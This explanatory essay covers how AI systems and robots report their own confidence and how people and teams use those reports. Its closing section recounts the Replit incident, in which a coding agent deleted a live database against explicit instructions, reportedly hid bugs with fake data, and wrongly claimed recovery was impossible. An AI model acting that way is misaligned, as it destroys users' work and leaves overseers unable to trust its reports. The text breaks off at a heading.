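Like the example, the formula also assumes that the person is equally good at cases that are hard for the AI and cases that are easy for it. This is generous, because a blurred scan is difficult for everyone. If the radiologist were right only half the time on the cases where B is unsure, she would get 77 answers right and would do better with A. A second version of the model lets the person's confidence vary from case to case, but still assumes that this variation is unrelated to variation in the AI's confidence.

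### An experiment with coloured dots

To test the model, Li and Steyvers recruited 110 people online. In each of 100 trials, participants watched dots in four colours scroll past for three seconds, then chose the most common colour and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could change their own. At the end of the trial they learned the correct colour. The researchers assigned each participant to one of five AIs, whose accuracy and sensitivity they had fixed in advance.

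| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

Among the four equally accurate AIs, people did better the more informative the AI's confidence was. The AI in the last row was right no more often than the participants, yet people who used it did significantly better than those who used any of the first three. Better sensitivity also made a person and an AI together more likely to beat whichever of them was better alone.

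Li and Steyvers regard their model as an upper bound because it assumes a person who knows exactly how reliable each confidence score is. For someone who is right 53 per cent of the time alone and works with the fourth AI, the simple formula gives about 82 per cent. Participants reached 78 per cent, so they used most, but not all, of the information.

These results probably overstate how much people benefit from the confidence scores of the AIs they actually use. The best AUROC in Cacioli's tests of language models was 0.806, which is nearer to the second row of the table than to the fourth. People in the second row finished only two percentage points above those whose AI gave useless confidence scores. GPT-5's 0.919 on medical questions is more promising. Participants also saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could learn what the AI's scores meant, whereas someone who asks a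 chatbot about a contract may never find out whether the answer was right.

The experiment does not require the AI to have access to its own processing. A score from an outside detector would help people as much as one based on introspection if it separated right from wrong answers equally well.

### A robot's estimate before it sets out

A person working with a robot often has to choose between letting it drive and steering it by remote control. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, gave 155 people this choice in an online game. Each person had to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. The task failed if the robot drove into a crater, and debris knocked the robot off course when it was driving itself. The person could switch between manual and automatic control at any time or abort the mission.

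Before each task, the robot's software simulated the automatic drive 100 times. A run earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for falling into a crater and lost one for each move. The software then compared the runs that ended above zero with those that ended below it:

ratio = (average gain × share of runs with a gain) / (average loss × share of runs with a loss)

If 80 runs reach the goal with about 70 points each and 20 end in a crater with about −120, the ratio is 56/24, or roughly 2.3. A robot that usually succeeds but sometimes fails badly can therefore score lower than you would expect from its success rate. The software converted the ratio to a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good", and the person read a sentence such as "the green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal".

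Teams failed significantly less often with these reports than without any. People also aborted more missions, so some of the avoided failures became aborts rather than successes. Aborting could still be sensible when a robot was about to fall into a crater, because teams in the game lost all five of a task's bonus points for a failure but only three for an abort.

Participants' stated trust hardly changed. Their ratings of the robot's capability and reliability were slightly higher with the reports, but neither difference was statistically significant. How well the robot drove had a much larger effect, of about one standard deviation. The reports did change who drove. Conlon and colleagues measured the division of control as

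control = (robot's moves − person's moves) / (robot's moves + person's moves)

which runs from −1, when the person makes every move, to +1, when the robot does. People drove significantly more after a "bad" or "very bad" report than after a "good" or "very good" one. For some participants, the researchers had replaced the estimates with words chosen at random, and people tended to follow those too. A robot with poor self-assessment can therefore lead people to take over when it would have managed, and to leave it alone when it needs help.

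The design leaves some doubt about why the reports helped. The simulations used the full layout of each task, while participants saw only the squares near the robot and those it had already explored, so they could also infer from a report of "very bad" that there were hazards ahead. A plain message that the route was dangerous might have worked just as well, but the experiment didn't test this. The estimate came from a model of the robot and its surroundings, so it would not have revealed a worn wheel unless the model included the wear.

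According to *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024), which sets out the method behind these reports, other experiments found similar effects in uncertain navigation and search tasks. One used a physical robot whose successes and failures people could see.

### Why an early estimate goes stale

An estimate the robot makes before the task uses only the information it had then. If debris falls across the route ten minutes later, the screen still shows "good confidence", and the person may rely on the robot more than if it had given no estimate. The robot could rerun its simulations every second, but this is slow and usually unnecessary.

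In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) propose repeating them only after a surprise. The first set of simulations predicts what the robot should observe at each later moment, with a probability for each possibility. When the actual observation e arrives, the robot computes a surprise index:

SI(e) = sum of p(x) over every possible observation x that is less probable than e

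The index is close to 1 for an ordinary observation and close to 0 for a very unlikely one. If the model predicts a position with a bell-shaped spread of half a metre and the robot is one metre off, the index is about 0.046. This is below the researchers' threshold of 0.05, so the robot would update its map, rerun the simulations and issue a new estimate.

Researchers tested repeated self-assessment in a simulation without human participants, using a delivery robot that chose among three destinations according to its own confidence estimates. A single estimate at the start worked as well as repeated ones when the obstacles stayed in place, but when the researchers moved them without the robot's knowledge, the robot that reassessed made significantly more deliveries. Its confidence also rose when obstacles disappeared, which is useful to a supervisor who has taken control and needs to know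 when to hand it back.

A year later the group moved to a real wheeled robot in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024). The average index was 0.91 when the robot had information about the sandbags in its path, 0.60 when it did not, and 0.26 when a cardboard box unexpectedly blocked the way. In simulation, checking for surprise took 0.003 seconds, while each new estimate took about 46 seconds. A more sensitive trigger made the estimates more accurate, but the robot spent more of its time on self-assessment. The researchers suggest a sensitive trigger for a rover on Mars and a less sensitive one for a food-delivery robot.

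They also ran ten demonstrations in which a supervisor watched the estimates. When the box appeared, the robot stopped and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor steered it around the box and returned control, and after another round of simulations the robot reported "very good confidence" and finished the route. But the supervisor was the paper's first author, so the demonstrations show that the system works, not that it improves other people's decisions.

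A surprise, like a self-model's prediction error, does not show what caused it. The new estimate can be no more accurate than the robot's updated map, and in these tests the robot identified obstacles from printed tags on them. Conlon and colleagues point out that a concrete block and a cardboard box can be the same size, but a robot can drive over only the box. Designers also have to choose which readings the robot monitors. A robot that monitors only its position will notice that it is stuck but not that it has dropped its parcel.

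### Talking with a robot about its task

A person may want more than a word on a scale. Frasca, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Can You Do This?*, built a system that answers spoken questions before, during and after a task, and demonstrated it on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, with a short dance. The robot stores each action as a script that lists the steps, the conditions that must hold and a probability of success. For an action it has never performed, it multiplies the probabilities of the steps:

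P(task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2) × … × P(step n)

If each of seven steps has a 98 per cent chance of success, the whole sequence has an 87 per cent chance. The system assumes 50 per cent for any basic step that is new to the robot, so it would give a dance of seven untried movements less than a 1 per cent chance, however easy they were.

Before the dance, the instructor asked the robot whether it could dance, how it would dance and how likely it was to succeed. The robot listed the movements and gave a probability of 0.9, which the researchers had entered beforehand. Halfway through, it correctly named the previous, current and next steps. Afterwards it raised the probability to 0.91667 because it had counted the new success.

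The answers about the steps depend on a record that the robot keeps while it acts. If the robot had been looking left instead of right, the record and the answer would both have been different. Gemini's story about reading its poem aloud had no such connection to what the model had done. The probability was much less informative about the robot's present state. The system would still have answered 0.9 in the middle of the dance, because it included the steps it had already finished. It also used the same figure for an action in any surroundings, although a cup is harder to pick up from a cluttered table than from an empty one.

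A later system from the same laboratory also detects faults. In *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices*, Thierauf, Law and colleagues (2024) wrapped plastic around one finger of a robot's gripper so that it could not close. The robot keeps separate records of how often its actions succeed in different circumstances, such as with a working gripper and with a jammed one. When the gripper unexpectedly fails to close, the robot looks for the record that best fits its recent results. From that record it can infer that other grasping actions, including ones it has not tried, will probably fail too. It then tells the person and proposes another way to do the task. In an online study, people preferred this robot to versions without these abilities, but that preference does not show that people work better with it.

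### When the planner is a language model

All of these robots used conventional planners or hand-written scripts. In some newer robots, a language model turns a person's instruction into a plan, and the robot's uncertainty often comes from the instruction itself. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes a method called KnowNo, in which the language model proposes several possible actions. Conformal prediction, also used in the robot alarms, then keeps enough of them for the set to include the right one at a chosen rate. The robot acts if only one action remains and asks the person if several do. For example, if there are two cups on the table and a person tells the robot to bring "the cup", it should ask which one.

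KnowNo lets a robot that is unsure what to do ask the person a question they can easily answer, but it does not cover doubt about whether an action succeeded. A robot that has missed the cup without registering the failure will not ask for help. In the same paper, the person can handle that case by pressing a button to make the robot plan again. This is sensible in a kitchen, where the person can see the cup, but less so in a collapsed building, where they may not be able to see what the robot has done.

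When a robot asks for help, the request has to make sense to someone who may not know how the robot works. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) judges requests by whether a human listener can act on them successfully, so an accurate report that the listener misunderstands would count as a failure. It compares listeners given expert and novice levels of information on 321 matched requests, and separately tests 24 requests that language models wrote.

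### What people do with an assistant's doubts

A long answer from a language model may be right about the disease and wrong about the dose, and a single confidence score cannot express that. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether it helps to say which part is doubtful. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had written in advance. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty. The other three saw it in different forms:

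- a single score that the model gave for the whole answer;
- a diagram of the argument, with a score from the model for each step;
- red shading behind individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

Participants could search the web and open links before they answered. The shaded words made them agree with the model more often. The single score and the diagram did not increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. The diagram also led people to check less for themselves. They apparently relied on the model's stated uncertainty instead of looking things up, which works poorly when the model is wrong but expresses little uncertainty. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, though the researchers note that the questions may have been too hard.

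Differences in detail alone may not explain the effects, because the three displays also differed in other ways. The shading came from token probabilities and the other two displays from the model's stated confidence, and a diagram takes more effort to read than a bar. Token probabilities are also a doubtful guide to truth, because a model may split probability between two equally good words or give a false one a high probability. Readers could then take large areas of unshaded text as confirmation. That might explain why people agreed more, but the researchers did not test it.

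### Why a correct warning may not help

Some warnings have little effect because people are used to them. Villavicencio and colleagues observe that users of the major chatbots often accept wrong answers without checking, even though the services always display a notice that the model can make mistakes. Because the notice applies to every answer, it doesn't help users choose which ones to check. People can also disregard specific warnings. In the 2022 robot game, participants still used automatic control some of the time after a "very bad" report, though much less than after a good one.

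A stronger warning may only make people more suspicious of everything an AI tells them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated numbers from images with a language model's advice. The experimenters tried a permanent disclaimer, shading of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance (accepting wrong answers) in at least some conditions, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance (accepting right answers as well as rejecting wrong ones). Some participants became more confident after making a poor choice.

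An example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 answers right and a user accepts 90 per cent of its answers, whether right or wrong. The user accepts 18 wrong answers and rejects 8 right ones. If a disclaimer lowers acceptance to 70 per cent for right and wrong answers alike, the user accepts 14 wrong answers and rejects 24 right ones. The disclaimer reduces overreliance by 4 wrong answers, but the user also loses 16 right ones. Only a signal that differs between right and wrong answers can reduce overreliance without this loss.

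Fluent wording can have the opposite effect. In another experiment in the review, explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether or not the answers were correct. People overrelied less when they saw sources or when a wrong explanation visibly contradicted itself, probably because they had something to check.

Small changes in wording also affect how much people rely on wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues cite research in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced this reliance more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. Designers could use this finding, but the phrase would help only if the model used it when it was more likely to be wrong. The participants who followed a robot's random reports show how readily people act on well-phrased statements that carry no information.

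Too many warnings are a problem even if each one is reasonable. At its most sensitive setting, Rogers and colleagues' failure predictor caught 88 per cent of failures in time but raised a false alarm in 64 per cent of successful attempts. With a robot that fails half the time, about 42 per cent of the predictor's alarms would be false. If the robot improved until it succeeded nine times in ten and the predictor's error rates stayed the same, about 87 per cent would be false. A supervisor would then have good reason to ignore the alarms, just when the robot had become reliable enough for one person to supervise several tasks.

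The experiments here are too short to show how quickly people reach that point, since each participant only answered eight questions or watched 100 sets of dots. There is some evidence that extra information about a system's work can burden people from the start. In a study that Villavicencio and colleagues describe, showing people the steps of a language model's decision process made them more critical but also overloaded them, and the joint results did not improve.

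### Better estimates and fixed rules

One option is to correct a robot's self-assessment before anyone sees it. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich train a second model that uses four features to judge the robot's first self-assessment. On a simulated navigation task and a manipulation task with a robot arm, the second model calibrated the estimates as well as standard statistical corrections did. Unlike those corrections, it also separated successes from failures very well even when the first self-assessment separated them badly, because it uses more information than the original score. This would help the people in the robot game who followed whatever report they received.

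Robots can also try to repair trust after a failure, but this is a different aim. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot that had failed a task showed a sad face and gave a scripted apology, asking for a second chance. The apology was the same whatever had caused the failure, so the person couldn't learn from it whether the next attempt would go better. Any trust gained this way has no basis in the robot's condition, whereas a report that the gripper was jammed and now closes properly would give the person a reason to trust the robot more.

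A more drastic approach is to let the confidence score determine how much the AI decides on its own, instead of relying on the person to interpret the score. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues describe a decision aid for monitoring ships in the Canadian Arctic. The aid learns from experts' decisions, and a second model predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely the aid is to be right about each ship. The aid may decide on its own if the score is above a threshold; otherwise, the operator has a larger part in the decision. The work is still in progress, and the team plans to measure accuracy, speed, workload and missed changes.

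For the radiologist with AI B, a rule of this kind would settle the 60 sure cases automatically and send her the other 40 without showing her B's answers. She would reach 85 right answers without having to resist B's weaker suggestions. Three of the automatic answers would be wrong, and she would never see them. Deciding those 60 cases herself would lead to more errors, because she would get only 42 right where B gets 57. If three errors are too many, the hospital can raise the threshold, which gives her more cases to decide, or look for an AI whose confidence separates its right and wrong answers better.

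## What changes when an AI works with several people

Radiologists are rarely the only hospital staff who rely on an AI's reading of a scan. A surgeon may operate based on it, a nurse may have to explain it to the patient, and an engineer may have to investigate why the system has become less reliable. Each needs different information about the AI's condition. They can also change that condition, because what one person tells a shared AI may affect what it does for the next person.

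### Who needs to know what

Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), written by an expert committee concerned mainly with military operations, applies the idea to teams that include an AI. It uses Mica Endsley's definition of team situation awareness, the degree to which every team member has the awareness their responsibilities require. A team can therefore fail when one member has a crucial fact but the member who needs it does not. Shared situation awareness covers only what members need to know in common.

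Suppose a robot is carrying supplies into a damaged building and its gripper motor starts to draw more current than usual. Under the definition, the robot would give each person a different report.

| Person | What the robot should report | When |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The grip may fail, how likely the next lift is to succeed, and what the robot will do next | Before the next lift, and again if the estimate changes |
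| Medic waiting for the supplies | The delivery may be late or may not arrive | While there is still time to arrange another |
| Technician | The current readings and the movements that produced them | When the robot returns, or on request |
| Team leader | Which of its assigned tasks the robot can still do | Before the leader assigns the next task |

The technician needs the raw facts, while the medic needs only the projection. All four reports depend on the same detected change, so if the robot misreads its motor current, it misinforms everyone. The four people may then take their agreement as confirmation, even though their information all came from the same source.

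The committee recommends tailoring displays to each role to avoid overload, with filters that let people see a colleague's information when they need it. It cites a meta-analysis that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. Those studies support the general framework, but they do not show that an AI's reports about itself improve a team's work, which the committee lists as an open question.

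Some evidence about shared displays comes from pairs of people. In *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), 25 pairs worked on a map task in which a guide, who could see a route, helped a follower draw it. Some guides could also watch the follower's drawing. Participants later reviewed their own actions and recorded what they had thought their partner understood. In the larger part of the dataset, they judged that their partner had understood and was aligned with them in about 66 per cent of actions when the guide could see the drawing, and 49 per cent when the guide could not. With so few pairs, the difference could be chance, and participants' judgements may not match what their partners actually understood.

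### Agents that change while people work with them

Team situation awareness assumes that teammates who keep comparing notes will come to agree about what is happening. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, argue that open-ended AI agents strain this assumption in three ways:

- *Trajectory uncertainty*: the agent chooses and revises its steps as it works, so nobody can know its course in advance.
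- *Epistemic uncertainty*: its explanations are fluent even when little evidence supports them.
- *Regime uncertainty*: a model update, a new tool or accumulated memory can make the same agent behave differently from one session to the next.

They conclude that regular updates could amplify a misunderstanding instead of correcting it, and that people could feel well informed while losing real oversight.

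The first problem arises in long research tasks, where agents often change direction and a forecast made at the start may describe a plan that the agent later abandons. Repeating the self-assessment after a surprise helps, as it did for the delivery robots, but only if the agent made a prediction that events can contradict. Regime uncertainty affects reports based on experience, so an agent that says it succeeds at 80 per cent of such tasks may be describing its record before last week's update. Operators can partly address this by logging updates and attaching a date and version number to every report, which requires no introspection by the agent.

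Lou and colleagues' argument is conceptual and limited to one person working with one agent. The problem is probably worse in a group. The National Academies committee observed that members of hastily formed teams often join at different times and work different shifts. Two colleagues may therefore disagree about the agent's condition even when each relies on a report that was correct when they received it.

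### One report, several readers

Two people can interpret an AI's confidence correctly and still have reason to act on it differently. Suppose an AI recommends a diagnosis with well-calibrated confidence of 75 per cent. If they disagree with it, a specialist who is right about such cases 85 per cent of the time should keep her own answer, while a trainee who is right 60 per cent of the time should accept the AI's.

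Words are harder to compare, since "fairly confident" could mean 60 per cent to one reader and 90 to another. A warning about "unusual activations" would mean nothing to most nurses. Direct evidence is lacking on how teammates with different expertise interpret the same self-report. The closest research is on robots' requests for help, but it tested listeners with expert and novice levels of information separately.

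An AI could adapt its report to each reader if it knew what each of them understood. The map task suggests that this would be difficult for current models. Chen, Lu and colleagues asked six language models to predict participants' next actions and thoughts. Participants' own notes about their thoughts helped to predict their behaviour, but the models had limited ability to infer those thoughts. For now, a fixed report format for each role is probably safer than having a model guess what a colleague already knows.

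### Pooling confidence

When several people and an AI judge the same case and their errors are independent, the correct way to combine their opinions is to convert each one's chance of being right, p, into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and add up the log-odds on each side.

Take a choice between two answers. Two people, each right 70 per cent of the time, agree with each other and disagree with an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time:

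people: 2 × ln(0.7/0.3) = 1.69

AI: ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39

When two people agree with each other but disagree with the AI, their answer should prevail, though only by a small margin. If each person is right 70 per cent of the time, the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, then out of 1,000 cases both people will be right and the AI wrong in 98 (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.2), and both people will be wrong and the AI right in 72 (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8). The people are therefore right in 98 of these 170 disagreements, or about 58 per cent.

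Now suppose the AI gives the same answers but reports 90 per cent confidence. Its log-odds rise to 2.20, which outweighs both people's combined, so the group always adopts the AI's answer. The group is then right in only about 42 per cent of these disagreements, and its accuracy over all cases falls from 82.6 to 80 per cent, the same as the AI alone.

The AI's stated confidence would have to exceed about 84 per cent to have this effect. Modest underconfidence would do no harm here, since the AI's opinion would still settle cases where the two people disagreed with each other.

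Better metacognitive sensitivity can improve the group's result even if the AI is no more accurate. Suppose that the AI is 95 per cent sure in half of its cases and 65 per cent sure in the rest, and is right that often in each. It still gets 80 per cent right overall. The group should follow the AI when it is 95 per cent sure, and otherwise follow the majority of its three members. The group will then be right in about 85.7 per cent of cases, three points more than when the AI always reports 80 per cent.

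All of these figures assume that errors are independent. In the extreme case, the second person copies the first, so their agreement adds no evidence. The group should then go with the AI's answer, since an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time will be right in 63 per cent of the disagreements. People also lose independence if they see the AI's answer before forming their own, so it would help for each person to write down a judgement first.

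Bahador Bahrami and colleagues studied pooling between people in *Optimally Interacting Minds*, published in 2010. Pairs judged which of two brief displays contained a target with slightly higher contrast, and discussed their answers when they disagreed. The researchers' model assumed that partners tell each other how confident they are and that the more confident one prevails. It predicts

s(pair) = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

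where s measures how sensitive a person's judgements are to differences in contrast. Two equally sensitive partners should do about 41 per cent better on this measure than either would alone. If one partner is less than about 0.41 times as sensitive as the other, the pair should do worse than its better member. The results fitted this pattern. The model's pairs give both partners' confidence the same weight, however reliable each partner is, and a group that accepts an AI's 90 per cent at face value makes the same kind of mistake.

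Most research on groups that include an AI has looked at other matters. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants designed for one user that came to involve other people. In one study of bargaining among several parties, people who edited, overrode or rejected the AI's recommendations sometimes made the proposed trades worse and left less for the other parties. They may have given the AI too little weight, unlike the group in the example, which gave it too much. The review proposes disclosing the AI's confidence in such settings, but does not present this as a tested remedy.

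### When one person's opinion counts twice

In a meeting, an AI often receives the members' opinions before it gives its own. Suppose the evidence alone supports answer A with 60 per cent confidence, and a senior consultant, who is right 70 per cent of the time, says she favours A. The AI combines the two and correctly reports 78 per cent. But the group then adds her opinion to the AI's, which counts her opinion twice.

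Two colleagues, each also right 70 per cent of the time, favour B. If the group counted every opinion once, it would choose B and be right in 61 per cent of such cases. Because it counts the consultant twice, it chooses A and is right in only 39 per cent. The AI's arithmetic is correct and it has flattered no one, but it has not made clear whose judgement its confidence includes.

The distortion would be greater if the AI also gave extra weight to people who are senior or insistent. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this might happen. The usual format for training and running chat models has a single user role, so developers have to put several people's messages into one block of text with a name in front of each. The training gives a model no rule for resolving conflicts between people, and the paper suggests models may instead favour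 assertive wording or the roles that appear most often.

That suggestion is a conjecture, but the paper's experiments tested 26 models on related tasks. In one, a model had to choose which user's instructions to follow, and performance fell substantially when the instructions conflicted, for example when a chief executive wanted to halt a project and an engineer wanted to continue it. In another, models had to keep information such as salaries confidential, and they did so less reliably as the conversation went on.

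Neither task measured the AI's confidence in a factual claim. A chief executive's rank is a good reason to stop a project when she orders it, but it is not evidence about what a scan shows. Models could plausibly treat rank as evidence, since they may adjust their confidence to suit a single user's beliefs. The review of assistants also describes agents that negotiated for one person and made concessions or revealed private limits under pressure from another. But these findings concern agreement with one user and behaviour in negotiations, not whether a senior group member's opinion changes an AI's stated confidence.

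As a simple precaution, the group can record the AI's estimate before the discussion and keep it separate from any later summary. If the estimate then rises from 60 to 78 per cent, the group can see that the increase came from the consultant and avoid counting her opinion twice.

### Whose input produced the answer?

A shared AI can report why it is working in a certain way only if it knows which person's input put it in its present state. *I Think Therefore You Are* (Esterle and Brown, 2020) proposes a general capacity of this sort for networked machines, called networked self-awareness, which is the ability to reason about how the actions of others affect the system.

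Current assistants often get even the simpler parts wrong. In the studies the review covers, they mistook one speaker for another, merged the beliefs of several participants, and used one person's history to personalise answers for someone else in households, care settings and shared cars. Voice assistants sometimes treated a bystander's remark as part of the user's request. In another case, two people's separate sessions in the same application shared a temporary store that did not distinguish between them.

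Better access to its own activations would not necessarily help a model identify who gave an instruction. If the instruction reaches the model as text without its author's name, the activations may contain no information about who wrote it. Engineers have to store the source with the text, much as the dancing robot kept a record of its steps.

*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when an agent reuses one person's instructions for another. In one example, two users make reasonable requests of an agent that answers questions about hospital records, and nobody attacks the system. The first user asks for the number of patients "last year" and explains that this means the past 12 months. The agent stores the exchange. When the second user later asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, the agent gives the number for the past 12 months.

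The researchers wrote 34 such local rules. They paired each with up to three later tasks on related subjects, all of which the agent could do correctly without the rule in its shared memory. They then ran each task three times with the rule present, using GPT-4o. The earlier user's rule changed the result in 60 and 71 per cent of runs on two hospital databases, and in 57 per cent of runs in a simulated office workspace. In the workspace, for instance, the agent posted a survey in the wrong channel because an earlier user had agreed that the main channel was only for official announcements.

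The researchers designed the rules to cause errors and chose later tasks that the rules might affect, so these rates are not estimates of how often the problem occurs in practice. The way the errors looked should worry users more than the rates. On one database, 98 per cent of the failures were wrong answers that the agent gave with no sign that anything was wrong. On the other, the agent did not answer in 41 per cent of the failures, which a user would at least notice.

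Yang, Li and colleagues also had a language model remove local rules before the agent stored an exchange. This worked well for conversations, lowering the rate in the workspace from 57 to 6 per cent. On the hospital databases, the rates fell only to 33 and 41 per cent. There the agent also stored program code from earlier answers, and a rule deleted from the text could survive in the code. A user who read the cleaned text would not see the rule that had changed the result.

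The researchers know exactly what they changed, as in concept injection, so after each run they could ask the agent whether it had relied on another user's rule and check its answer. This would test self-report on a kind of change that, unlike an added vector, can happen in ordinary work.

### Sharing methods without sharing preferences

Keeping every user's memory separate would prevent much of this contamination, but the agent would have to learn the same procedure again for each user. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a compromise called ShareMem. Agents share general procedures, such as how to approach a kind of coding task, and notes on which preferences to look up. The preferences themselves, such as how to name variables, come only from the current user's memory.

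The table shows scores from 0 to 100 on coding tasks that span many sessions with changing instructions. In the middle column, the agent also received other users' preferences, labeled with their source and marked as hints without authority.

| Model | Own memory only | Shared procedures and preferences | Shared procedures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 66.4 | 67.4 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 78.4 | 77.2 | 78.5 |
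| Gemma 4-26B | 56.2 | 50.1 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.1 | 63.0 | 69.0 |

Sharing only procedures helped every model, though DeepSeek's gain was negligible. When other people's preferences were also available, three of the four models did worse than with the user's own memory alone. The labels did not prevent this, so an AI can have accurate information about where an instruction came from and still let it interfere with work for someone else. Results were more mixed on tasks such as ordering deliveries and booking travel, where other users' preferences sometimes did no harm. All the tests used benchmark tasks without human participants.

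Withholding other people's information also protects their privacy. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a search of pooled memory returned another user's entries. The risk is greater in a group conversation, where one disclosure reaches several people. The review of assistants includes a comparison in which models revealed more private information in groups than in similar one-on-one conversations.

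When an AI works with several people, explaining its own uncertainty can conflict with keeping a confidence. If it is unsure about a schedule because a team member told it privately that she may resign, a full explanation of its doubt would reveal what she said. It could say that it has relevant information it cannot share, but in a team of three even that may reveal too much. Designers have to decide in advance who may see the source of a report as well as its content.

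An AI working with a group also has to choose when to speak. Many voice assistants wait for a pause, but according to the review, this fails when several people talk, because a silence may mean that someone is thinking and an overlap may be harmless. An assistant can then interrupt with a minor doubt or stay silent about a serious one. Some researchers have trained assistants to use cues such as gaze and conversational role, but they studied when to take a turn in general, not when to report trouble.

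Group members have asked for some of the information that team situation awareness would require. In a study of assistants that combine several people's preferences, participants wanted to see which preferences the AI had considered or omitted, how it had resolved conflicts and where it was still uncertain. Researchers have tested few such remedies. Chen and colleagues found 118 instances of risk in the 58 studies they reviewed, and researchers had built or tested a response to only 32.

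### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied how well an AI monitors itself while it works with several people. Studies of confidence have used one person at a time, and studies of shared assistants have mostly varied the assistant's memory, instructions or turn-taking. The National Academies committee asked in 2022 whether an AI's awareness of its own limits improves coordination with people, and that question remains open for groups.

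An experiment could use the pooling example almost unchanged. Pairs of people would judge 100 cases with an AI that gives every pair the same answers and is right 80 per cent of the time. For some pairs, the AI would always report 80 per cent confidence. For others, it would report either 95 or 65 per cent confidence and be right at the reported rate. A third set of pairs would see the same two numbers in random order, to show how much people follow a confident report when it is uninformative.

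Each person would record a private answer before seeing the AI's answer and again before the discussion, so that the researchers could separate the AI's effect from the partner's. To measure team situation awareness, the researchers would occasionally stop the task and ask each person how reliable the AI currently was. In another version, only one partner would receive the AI's confidence, and the researchers would test whether it reached the other in time. They could also measure how far the AI's stated confidence moved when a confederate, introduced as either a senior expert or a novice, gave it an opinion first.

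If pairs combined the opinions perfectly, informative confidence would raise their accuracy from 82.6 to about 85.7 per cent. A study would need about 23 pairs in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that small at the usual 5 per cent significance level, even if all pairs were equally skilled. Real pairs differ in skill and use confidence imperfectly, so the study would need to be considerably larger.

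## What systems in use have told people about their own state

Outside the laboratory, nobody sets an AI system's state in advance, so people usually learn that it has described itself wrongly only when something else contradicts it. Reports of such cases can show that a failure happens and what harm it causes, but not how often it happens, because people tend to report disasters rather than correct self-descriptions. The reports also rarely reveal the mechanism, since users and journalists can't see the model's activations.

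They can often settle the simpler question of whether the system had the relevant information at all. The system may have lacked the information, failed to use information it had or could get, or produced a plausible account without consulting anything. One incident can involve more than one of these faults.

### A coding agent that ruled out recovery

Replit's service lets customers build software by telling an AI agent what they want, known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, an investor at the venture capital firm SaaStr Fund, spent about 100 hours building an app with it in July 2025 and posted about it on X. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he complained on 17 July that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and reports.

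The agent then deleted the app's live database, although Lemkin had told it to change nothing. According to SaaStr's own account, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, after ignoring eleven warnings in capital letters.

The agent also told Lemkin that rolling back the database was impossible because it had destroyed all earlier versions. Lemkin wrote in a post of 18 July, reproduced by LatestLY, that the rollback worked. Fortune (2025) also reports that he recovered the data, but describes the recovery as manual.

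Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", and SaaStr gives the same reason. Yet Replit's quick-start documentation, quoted by The Stack, explains that a rollback also reverses database changes. The agent apparently lacked this information but answered as though it had it. A system that could detect this gap in its knowledge would have replied that it didn't know, or suggested trying a rollback to find out.

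SaaStr calls the answer deception and believes it nearly prevented the recovery. The effect on the recovery is easy to accept, since a user who trusts such an answer has no reason to try a rollback. The charge of deception is doubtful, because to deceive Lemkin the agent would have needed some internal representation that a rollback was possible, and the missing documentation makes that less likely. Fortune says the agent may have made the answer up or may have been unaware of the option.

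The agent also explained the deletion by saying that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. An engineer could use the log to confirm the empty results, but not the panic. A programmer who had wiped a client's data might well give the same excuse, so the agent may only have been imitating what people say.

Replit responded by giving the agent access to the documentation and separating the development database from the live one. Access to the documentation should correct the agent's answer about rollbacks, but it won't help the agent detect other gaps in its information. According to the documentation, a rollback also returns the agent's conversation to the earlier point, so an agent questioned after the recovery could deny the deletion without contradicting anything in its own record.

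### A confession after the fact

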